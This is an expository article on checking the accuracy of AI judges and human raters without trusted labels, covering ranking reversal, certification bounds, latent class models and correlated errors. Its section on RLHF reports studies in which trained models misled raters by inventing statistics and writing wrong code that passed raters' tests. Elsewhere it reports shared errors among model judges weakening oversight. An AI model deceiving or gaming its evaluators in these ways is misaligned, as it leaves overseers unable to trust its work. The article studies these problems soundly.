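*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning made most specialised judges more consistent, for example less likely to change their verdict when two answers swapped places. This doesn't settle whether such judges resemble A or B, because a judge can repeat its raters' mistakes consistently.

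### When a weaker reference reverses the ranking

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a weaker reference can reverse an entire ranking, not just cause a single wrong choice such as B over A. The paper considers an automated judge whose labels are treated as correct when evaluating stronger models, but the proof applies equally to human raters whose labels are treated as correct when evaluating stronger judges.

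Their Proposition 1 concerns questions with two possible labels. If every classifier in a set is strictly better than a labeller, meaning that it is right on every item the labeller gets right, then ranking the classifiers by agreement with the labeller exactly reverses their order by accuracy.

The proof is short. Let the labeller be right on a share *a* of the items. Every classifier is right on those items too, so it matches the labeller on all of them. On the remaining items the labeller is wrong, and a classifier can match it only by also being wrong. All of a classifier's mistakes fall on these items, so a classifier with accuracy *c* matches the labeller on a further share 1 − *c*:

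agreement = *a* + (1 − *c*)

If a labeller is right 80% of the time, classifiers with accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95% can agree with it at most 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, respectively. They reach these limits when the labeller shares every mistake they make.

Few real systems are strictly better than another in this sense. Judge A is not, since it is wrong on 40 answers that the raters got right. But Dorner and colleagues cite Mania and Sra, who found that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is usually also better item by item, with few exceptions.

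They illustrate the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They created a series of fictitious models by correcting more and more of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, then scored these models against GPT-4's answers instead of the official key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was far from the true one. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79%, to mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The ranking was again badly wrong, though not fully reversed. The proposition doesn't strictly apply to MMLU, because its questions have more than two options, so two models that are both wrong may still give different answers.

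Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. This penalizes the best models most, and those are usually the ones developers most want to compare.

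Rankings also depend on the quality of the human raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading translation systems. Their ranking differed substantially from that of crowd workers, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers. A developer who validated one of those metrics only against the crowd workers would have counted its better judgments as errors.

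### Certifying that a judge beats its raters

Xu and colleagues certify a judge when a lower bound on its accuracy exceeds an upper bound on the raters' average accuracy. Neither bound requires correct labels.

To get the upper bound for *K* raters, let *a*ᵢⱼ be the agreement rate between raters *i* and *j*, counting each rater's agreement with themselves as 1. Then

average accuracy of the raters ≤ *U* = √((1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ)

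The proof works as it did for two equally accurate raters. If one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, then *a*ᵢⱼ is at least *h*ᵢ*h*ⱼ for every pair, where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two raters' accuracies. The average of *h*ᵢ*h*ⱼ over all pairs is the square of the average accuracy, so taking the square root gives the bound.

Counting self-agreement makes *U* too high for small panels, so Xu and colleagues also use an approximate version that leaves it out. This version is a valid upper limit on the raters' average accuracy if they are all equally accurate, but it can be too low if they aren't. Suppose one rater is always right and another is right 60% of the time. They agree on 60% of the items, so the approximate limit is √0.60 ≈ 77.5%, but their average accuracy is 80%.

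The lower bound on the judge's accuracy, *L*, is its agreement with the pooled label. The bound holds if, on items where the pooled label is wrong, the judge gives the correct label at least as often as any particular wrong one. When the judge matches a correct pooled label, it is right. When it matches a wrong one, it has made the same mistake, but by assumption it correctly labels at least as many other items where the pooled label is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at least as high as its agreement.

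Both bounds come from a sample, so Xu and colleagues add a confidence score. For *N* items it is

*S* = 1 − exp(−2*Nt*₁²) − exp(−2*Nt*₂²), with *L* − *t*₁ = √(*U*² + *t*₂)

Here *t*₁ is an allowance for overestimating the judge's agreement with the pooled label, and *t*₂ is an allowance for underestimating the raters' agreement with each other. Together they account for the whole gap between the bounds. The user chooses the split that maximizes *S*.

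Suppose five raters, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, label the 1,000 answers, and judge A marks them too.

1. Any two raters agree on 68% of the answers. Including self-agreement, the average over all 25 pairs is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.68)/25 = 0.744, so *U* is 86.3%. The approximate limit is √0.68 = 82.5%.
2. The majority vote of the five is right on 94.2% of the answers. Judge A agrees with it on 0.95 × 0.942 + 0.05 × 0.058 = 89.8%, which is *L*.
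3. *L* is above both limits, so the method correctly certifies that A is more accurate than the average rater.
4. The confidence score is about 97% with the approximate limit but only about 32% with the strict one. With 10,000 answers, it would be above 99.9% even with the strict limit.

Pooling is essential here because A's agreement with a single rater is 77%, below both limits. No judge could exceed the strict limit against a single rater of average accuracy without repeating some of that rater's mistakes.

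### Coloured shapes, film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with known answers. For each task, they generated 100 images of 20 to 40 objects and asked ten crowd workers to name the most common of three colours or five shapes. They also trained two object detectors per task, a strong one on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128. The lower bounds never exceeded the detectors' true accuracy. The method certified the strong detector once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. For the weak colour detector, which was only slightly better than the workers, the two bounds stayed very close.

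They then applied the method to published results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. The table shows the model with the highest agreement on each test. All three date from 2020.

| Test | Items | Labels per item | Strict limit for raters | Approximate limit | Best model's agreement | Confidence |
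|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five levels | 2,210 | 3 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 | not certified |
| SST, positive or negative | 1,821 | 3 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.9999 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that some models had probably already surpassed the average annotator on these tasks. But the near-certainty on SNLI depends on the approximate limit. With the strict limit, the same formula gives a confidence of only about 0.7.

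### Testing the assumptions

The upper bound's assumption about raters is usually plausible, because some items are easier than others and most raters get those right. On the colour task, workers were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. On the shape task, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. The assumption fails if raters' mistakes overlap less than they would by chance. For example, if two raters each miss 20% of the flawed proofs in a set but never the same ones, they agree on 60% of the flawed proofs. The approximate upper bound is then 77.5%, which is below their actual accuracy of 80%.

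The upper bound on the raters' accuracy still holds when they share mistakes, but it is looser. Raters who always make the same mistakes agree 100% of the time, so the bound is 100% and no judge can exceed it.

The lower bound fails more easily. With two labels, it holds only if the judge is right on at least half of the items the raters get wrong. A judge that has learned from raters can do worse than that by repeating their mistakes. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but a guesser's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Judge A satisfies it, since it is right on 190 of the 200 items the raters get wrong. Judge B is right on only 50 of them, so its 92% agreement with the raters is not a lower bound on its accuracy, which is 82%.

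Both colour detectors were right on every image that the majority of workers got wrong. The strong shape detector was right on 89.5% of such images and the weak one on 57.9%, so the assumption held. These percentages match 17 and 11 out of 19, which suggests that they rest on very few images. The detectors were trained on generated images, not on the workers' labels, so they could not have picked up the workers' habits. The models tested on SST and SNLI were trained on human labels, and nobody has the correct labels needed to check whether the assumption holds for them.

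When the assumption fails, the method can certify a judge that is worse than the average rater. For example, suppose a panel that checks proofs has one specialist who is always right and two generalists who misjudge the same 40% of proofs. The majority vote always follows the generalists, so it is right only 60% of the time, while the three raters' average accuracy is 73%. A judge that reproduces the majority vote perfectly has an *L* of 100%, above the strict limit of 90.7%. With 1,000 proofs, the method would certify this judge as better than the average rater with a confidence above 99.8%. That confidence accounts only for sampling error, so more proofs would push it closer to 100%.

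Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in some settings, for instance if some annotators collude, and recommend collecting some correct labels to test them. In the running example, 100 randomly chosen answers with trusted verdicts would include about 20 that the raters had mislabelled. Judge A would be right on about 19 of those and judge B on about 5. Even this small set would therefore distinguish the judges, but it is difficult to find someone who can supply the trusted verdicts.

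The method also assumes that each item has exactly one correct label. If raters disagree because an item is indeterminate, their disagreement lowers the limit on their accuracy even though nobody has made a mistake, and the judge looks superhuman by comparison. Sentence pairs like those in SNLI often allow more than one reading. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticizes claims of superhuman performance more broadly, arguing that serious flaws in the language benchmarks of the time distorted comparisons between people and models.

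Even when every assumption holds, the certificate compares the judge only with the average rater. If one of five raters is always right and the other four are right 75% of the time, the average accuracy of all five is 80%. Judge A beats that average with 95%, but replacing the best rater with it would add 50 mistakes per 1,000 answers.

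## How less able raters go wrong

Judge B matched the raters so often because their mistakes followed a pattern it could repeat. The case against using agreement to validate judges therefore depends on the empirical claim that raters who judge work beyond their ability rely on visible signs, such as fluency, length and a confident tone, and so tend to be wrong about the same outputs.

### A model trained for approval

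In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and asked people to check outputs from before and after the training. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using a reward model trained to predict those ratings.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes and a copy of the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The correct verdicts came from untimed readers for the reading task and from full sets of test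 cases for the programming task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Raters who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

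The models' answers were barely more correct after training, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. The raters also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

The trained reading model was better at making up evidence. In one case it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of those tests, while wrong programs written before the training typically failed the first one.

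In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in Wen and colleagues' training setup. The code for the reading task cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. The model therefore usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings, using a newer model, reward and accuracy rose together. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting inputs is common, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates supervisors who have no time to read it.

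This critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about raters much less. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and the raters' mistakes count regardless of how the model came to produce the output. Even with the passage in front of them, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that the trained model had argued for.

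### Explanations, length and expectations

An explanation should help a rater, because it can expose the step where an answer goes wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability, meaning how well an explanation lets a rater tell whether the answer is correct. To measure it, they first collect verdicts on answers without explanations. This gives four groups: right answers that the rater accepted (TP), wrong answers that the rater rejected (TN), wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP) and right answers that the rater rejected (FN). For each group, *v* is the share of answers that a rater judges correctly with the explanation, and the overall score is the average:

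*v*(balanced) = ¼(*v*(TP) + *v*(TN) + *v*(FP) + *v*(FN))

A rater who accepts everything gets 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues then tested 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition math problems from the MATH500 dataset. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one, and had no scratch paper and at most four minutes per answer. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference was about four judgments in 150, so the explanations did not help, but there is little evidence that they did harm. The task was also within these students' ability. They had passed a screening test that involved finding errors in a model's explanations, and they could usually judge an answer correctly without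 an explanation.

Less able raters may benefit more from explanations. When Zhu and colleagues had three language models give instant verdicts on the same 40 answers, accuracy rose from 55.0% without explanations to 84.8% with them. Accuracy without explanations was low partly because the researchers had picked the items so that half of a model's instant verdicts were wrong.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions and often failed to spot the wrong ones. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers but left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch. Depending on answer length, participants had an estimated 71% to 81% chance of judging a correct answer correctly, but only a 25% to 54% chance of judging an altered one correctly. They did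 best on altered answers of medium length (54%, against 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones), so longer answers were not simply more convincing. These differences may come from the particular questions, though, because there were only seven altered answers across the three length groups.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) supports the idea that raters reward visible effort. An answer's depth and number of references strongly influenced how satisfied evaluators were, even when its quality was questionable. The evaluators also collapsed a detailed list of criteria into a few overall impressions. If raters do this, good agreement on ten criteria may be good agreement on only two or three.

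Raters' confidence gives little warning of these mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters endorsed more wrong arguments with 100% confidence after the model's training than before it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments with and without logical fallacies. The fallacies affected their confidence much less than their ratings of the logic.

What raters have heard about a model also affects their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six models to create an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence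 at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed as people used the models, but it did not disappear.

The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the actual model. But quality did not predict how people's ratings changed. Its standardised coefficient (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one) was −0.01 for ratings of usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 for ratings of intelligence. Whether the model had met the person's expectations was a stronger predictor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 respectively.

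Part of this contrast may come from noise. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the humans' scores correlated with each other. This noise weakens any relation between quality and ratings. The participants also rated a model as a whole after working with it, which is more like answering a satisfaction survey than checking a proof. Hiding the models' names, as many validations do, removes the most obvious source of expectations, although raters may still recognise a model by its style.

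### Experts who check AI work

Experts also accept wrong outputs, though less often than novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

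*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports the same tendency among non-specialists and junior trainees, who agreed with incorrect AI output more often. It adds that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. This is a problem for validation because raters are most likely to defer on the outputs that most need a competent rater.

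In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 family doctors edited AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of these faulty drafts on average, according to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. However, the doctors' task was to answer patients, and a rater whose only job is to find errors might look harder.

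Experts do well when they have something to check the output against. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to realise that something is missing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists. The notes of doctors who used it were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not just copy the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

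Mathematicians have also found errors in polished AI proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten unpublished questions from mathematicians' own research. The AI systems the organisers tested failed on nearly all of them, but produced long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance. The errors were explained by the mathematicians who had posed the questions, who knew their problems far better than an ordinary rater of a research proof would.

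*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of human verdicts on AI-written proofs, reports grading accuracy of 90.4% for humans and 89.3% for GPT-5, or 90.8% when GPT-5 takes a majority vote over several attempts. The human figure comes from proofs that two people graded, so it doesn't account for flaws that both missed.

### Time, pay, training and pooling

Researchers can argue that better working conditions would remove most of these errors. The reading task gives good evidence that more time would help. Its correct answers came from panels of three to five people without a time limit, so people can evidently answer these questions if they have long enough. The raters in that experiment lacked time more than ability. Extra time helps less when the rater lacks the necessary knowledge.

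Paying raters more for correct verdicts did not prevent the errors. Wen and colleagues paid raters in the reading task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, a confident correct verdict earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1. The study had no flat-pay group for comparison, so the bonuses may have reduced errors somewhat.

The evidence on training is similar. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic scores averaged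 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The trial had no group without access to advice, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other group.

In a follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some physicians saw a warning light beside each piece of advice, along with ChatGPT's general accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the advice. The light was based on the average rating of three other language models. Raters who use such a light may judge better, but their verdicts are no longer independent of AI judges, so their agreement with an AI judge is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate.

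Pooling ratings removes slips and averages out differences in strictness. It also helps when raters have different gaps in their knowledge, as long as most of them get each item right. Pooling increases errors when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose five people vote on each wrong answer in the reading task, all wrong answers are equally convincing and the votes are independent. Before training with the reward model for this task, a single rater accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers, and the majority of five would accept 33%. After training, a single rater accepted 65.1%, and the majority would accept 77%.

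Standard reliability checks would not catch this. After training, two individual raters would agree on 55% of the wrong answers, and two panels of five would agree on 64%. The pooled labels would look more reliable even though more of them would be wrong.

Real outputs vary in how convincing they are, so pooling raters' verdicts will correct mistakes on some and reinforce them on others. In the study by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, so a majority vote would have approved all four.

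### What a judge learns from such ratings

When developers train or select a judge to match ratings, they favor whatever predicts those ratings best, which may not be correctness. In a pilot study for Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate them, the researchers built an automatic grader that accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The grader's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who chose between judges by their correlation with these raters would therefore have preferred the two-test grader to a perfect judge.

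These figures also show that the raters shared many errors. Spearman's attenuation formula implies that a perfect judge would have correlated with them at √0.63, or 0.79, if their errors had been independent.

What a judge learns also depends on the information it is given. The original reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they had little to reward except how convincing the argument sounded. In the corrected setup, the reward model was also given the story, and training against it made the answers more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues removed the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy was significantly lower.

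Judges can also become easier to convince when the model they grade has learned from preferences. Zhu and colleagues had three small commercial models judge answers to school arithmetic problems from an open model, Tulu3.1-8B, at different stages of its training. Of the wrong answers the judges had accepted without an explanation, they rejected 71.7% after reading explanations the model wrote before preference training, and 60.2% after reading explanations it wrote afterward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to more fluent explanations, but the trained model may also have made fewer mistakes, leaving ones that were harder to spot. Rewording the explanations in a more professional, structured or simple style, without changing their content, consistently made errors harder to detect on the arithmetic problems but had small and inconsistent effects on most tests.

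Automated judges do not share every human bias to the same degree. *Label Over Logic?* found that labeling a comment as written by a person or an AI biased people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested how superficial cues affect automated judges and found clear differences between models.

In mathematics, some automated judges make mistakes much like those of a reader who goes by appearance. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that ProofGrader, a judge that uses OpenAI's o3 model, sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose sections and lemmas followed the marking scheme even though the central claim was false. ProofGrader was not lenient overall, as it scored 10.8% of solutions over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared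 another judge with human experts on 840 solutions to olympiad-style problems. That judge sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct solutions that took an unusual approach.

These judges may have learned from human ratings to rely on appearance, or they may do it for the same reason people do, because they can't follow the argument. The researchers found the mistakes by comparing the judges with experts who could follow it.

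## Estimating a judge's accuracy when no label can be trusted

Finding a judge's mistakes in this way takes an expert who can follow the work, and there may be no such expert for some of what models now write. Researchers can still collect verdicts from several imperfect labellers and study who agrees with whom. Xu and colleagues use these patterns to bound the raters' average accuracy. Latent class models go further and estimate each labeller's accuracy, but they require a stronger assumption about errors. Adjudication is another option if someone can settle the cases where two labellers disagree, but it has its own bias, which medical statisticians worked out in the 1990s.

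### Accuracy from patterns of agreement

A latent class model treats the correct verdict on each item as a hidden ("latent") variable. It assumes that every labeller has fixed error rates and that, among items with the same correct verdict, labellers make mistakes independently of one another. Fitting the model gives the error rates that best explain the labellers' verdicts.

With three labellers and two possible verdicts, the calculation takes only a few lines. Suppose each labeller is as likely to fail a good answer as to pass a bad one, and let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be their accuracies. The formula for agreement under independent errors can be rearranged as

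2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

Call the left side *c*₁₂. It is 0 for two labellers who match half the time and 1 for two who always match. The product *c*₁₂ · *c*₁₃ contains (2*a*₁ − 1) twice and the other two factors once each, and those two factors multiply to *c*₂₃. Therefore

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂ · *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

If two raters are each right on 80% of the answers and a judge is right on 95%, the raters agree with each other on 68% of the answers and with the judge on 77%, so the values of *c* are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.54. For the judge, the formula gives 0.54 × 0.54/0.36 = 0.81, which has a square root of 0.9 and corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. For either rater, it gives 0.36 × 0.54/0.54 = 0.36, which has a square root of 0.6 and corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. The formula recovers all three accuracies without any verdict known to be correct.

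The root could also be negative. Two raters who are right 20% of the time and a judge that is right 5% of the time would produce the same three agreement rates, so the user has to assume that the labellers are right more often than not. This assumption is usually reasonable, but in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the raters were wrong more often than not after the model was trained.

Dawid and Skene published the general version of the method in 1979. It allows any number of labellers and labels, and lets a labeller be stricter with one kind of item than with another. It works by repeated guessing:

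1. Start with a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and estimate how often each labeller gives each label to each kind of item.
3. Use these rates to recompute the probability of each verdict on every item, which gives accurate labellers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Weighting verdicts by accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose good and bad proofs are equally common, and two raters who are each 80% accurate pass a proof that a 95% accurate judge fails. Each rater's verdict multiplies the odds that the proof is valid by 80/20 = 4, and the judge's verdict divides them by 95/5 = 19. The odds are then 16 to 19, so under the model the proof is slightly more likely to be invalid than valid.

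In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. For a judge and a rater, the populations could be the answers of a weak model and those of a strong one. Each set gives three independent figures (how often both pass an answer, only the judge does, or only the rater does). The resulting six figures match the six unknowns, which are the share of good answers in each set and two error rates for each labeller. The solution requires the error rates to be the same in both sets, but they probably aren't here, because a stronger model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. In the reading task, for example, raters accepted many more of the wrong answers after the model's training.

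Doctors often have no definitive test to compare a new one with, and latent class models have become common in research on infectious diseases. *Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies* gives the example of blood tests for past infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Three kinds of test exist, and none is a gold standard. The paper states the usual condition that the tests must err independently.

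### When two labellers share mistakes

Now suppose that the two 80% raters make most of their mistakes on the same answers. Both are wrong on 15% of the answers and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they agree on 90%. The judge is still right on 95% and errs independently of the raters, so it still agrees with each of them on 77%. Only the raters' agreement with each other has changed, which raises *c* for that pair from 0.36 to 0.80.

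For the judge, the formula now gives 0.54 × 0.54/0.80 = 0.36, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. For the raters, it gives 0.80, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. The formula has almost exactly swapped the judge's accuracy with the raters'.

The fitted model would also be overconfident. When the two raters agree with each other and the judge differs, it assigns a probability of about 99% to the raters being right, but in this example the judge is right in 79% of those cases.

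With three labellers, nothing in the agreement rates would reveal the problem, because three rates can nearly always be explained by three accuracies. A fourth labeller makes a check possible. If all errors are independent, the products *c*₁₂·*c*₃₄, *c*₁₃·*c*₂₄ and *c*₁₄·*c*₂₃ must be equal, since each one multiplies the same four factors. Suppose a second judge joins, right on 90% of the answers and independent of everyone else. The products are then 0.576, 0.259 and 0.259, so some of the labellers must share errors. But two different explanations fit:

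| | Raters share errors | Judges share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the first judge | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the second judge | 90% | 77% |

Both explanations produce the same six agreement rates. If half of the answers are good, they also predict the same frequency for every combination of the four verdicts, so having the same four labellers mark more answers would never show whether the two judges are excellent and the raters mediocre, or the reverse. Choosing between the explanations requires outside knowledge about which labellers are likely to share mistakes.

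Medical researchers can sometimes get this knowledge from biology. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* analyses four chlamydia tests given to every patient in a study. Two of them rely on the same mechanism, amplifying the bacterium's DNA, so the statistical model allows their errors to be correlated. It treats the other two, a DNA probe and a culture, as independent. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes a person or a language model misjudge a proof.

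Errors can also overlap without a common bias, because some items are harder than others. Suppose three raters are each right on 95% of the easy half of a set and 65% of the hard half, with independent errors within each half. Each rater's overall accuracy is 80%, but each pair agrees on 72.5% of the items instead of the 68% expected if errors were independent across the whole set. The formula therefore estimates each rater's accuracy at 83.5%.

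### Panels of language models

Researchers who have few human raters might fill the panel with language models, which makes independence harder to defend. At the extreme, a judge and an exact copy of it always agree, so *c* is 1 for that pair. The formula then gives both an accuracy of 100%, whatever their true accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA, which refines error consistency in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a mismatch, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice:

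κ_p = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from its own answer probabilities. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two such independent models that are each right on 60% of ten-option questions would agree on 0.36 + 0.16/9 ≈ 38% of them. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 60%, κ_p is 0.36.

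Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges are more generous to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects, as correct or wrong without seeing the official answers. The average correlation between a judge's scores for different models and the models' similarity to the judge was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models resemble a good judge more. Controlling for accuracy left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

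Stronger judges may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues warn that this could undermine juries of models, since a jury is only useful if its members make different mistakes. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, not essays or proofs, and from models available in early 2025.

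Newer judges of free-text answers also make many of the same errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Both were lenient on the strongest models, jointly accepting 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Errors were counted against human verdicts, so some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes by people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by JEV, another cheap judge, which returns a verdict and probabilities but no text.

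A latent class model fitted to such a panel would tend to overestimate the models' accuracy because they make the same mistakes, as it did with the two raters, and could rate a more accurate independent expert below them.

Peer prediction has the same weakness. Economists devised this family of scoring rules to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. One simple rule takes the rate at which a labeller and a peer agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which their verdicts on different items match. The subtraction removes any reward for passing everything, and when errors are independent, careful and honest labelling scores highest. But this score is just the numerator of Cohen's kappa. If judges A and B from the earlier example and the raters each pass half of the answers, verdicts on different answers match 50% of the time. A then scores 0.77 − 0.50 = 0.27 and B scores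 0.42, although B makes more than three times as many mistakes.

### Screening judges for a dental coach

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) make a more modest use of agreement between judges. They were building an AI coach for dental hygiene students and, before collecting any expert grades, wanted to narrow down the candidate judges and the two small language models that might serve as the coach. Five judges scored the models' feedback on seven qualities, such as correctness, safety and hallucination. Three judges ran on local hardware, and two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial models.

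In the first five of the procedure's six stages, the researchers defined what to measure, checked the raw scores for faults, compared the local judges with the commercial ones, tested for favouritism towards related models, and checked whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. They proposed the sixth stage, comparing the judges with experts, but did not carry it out.

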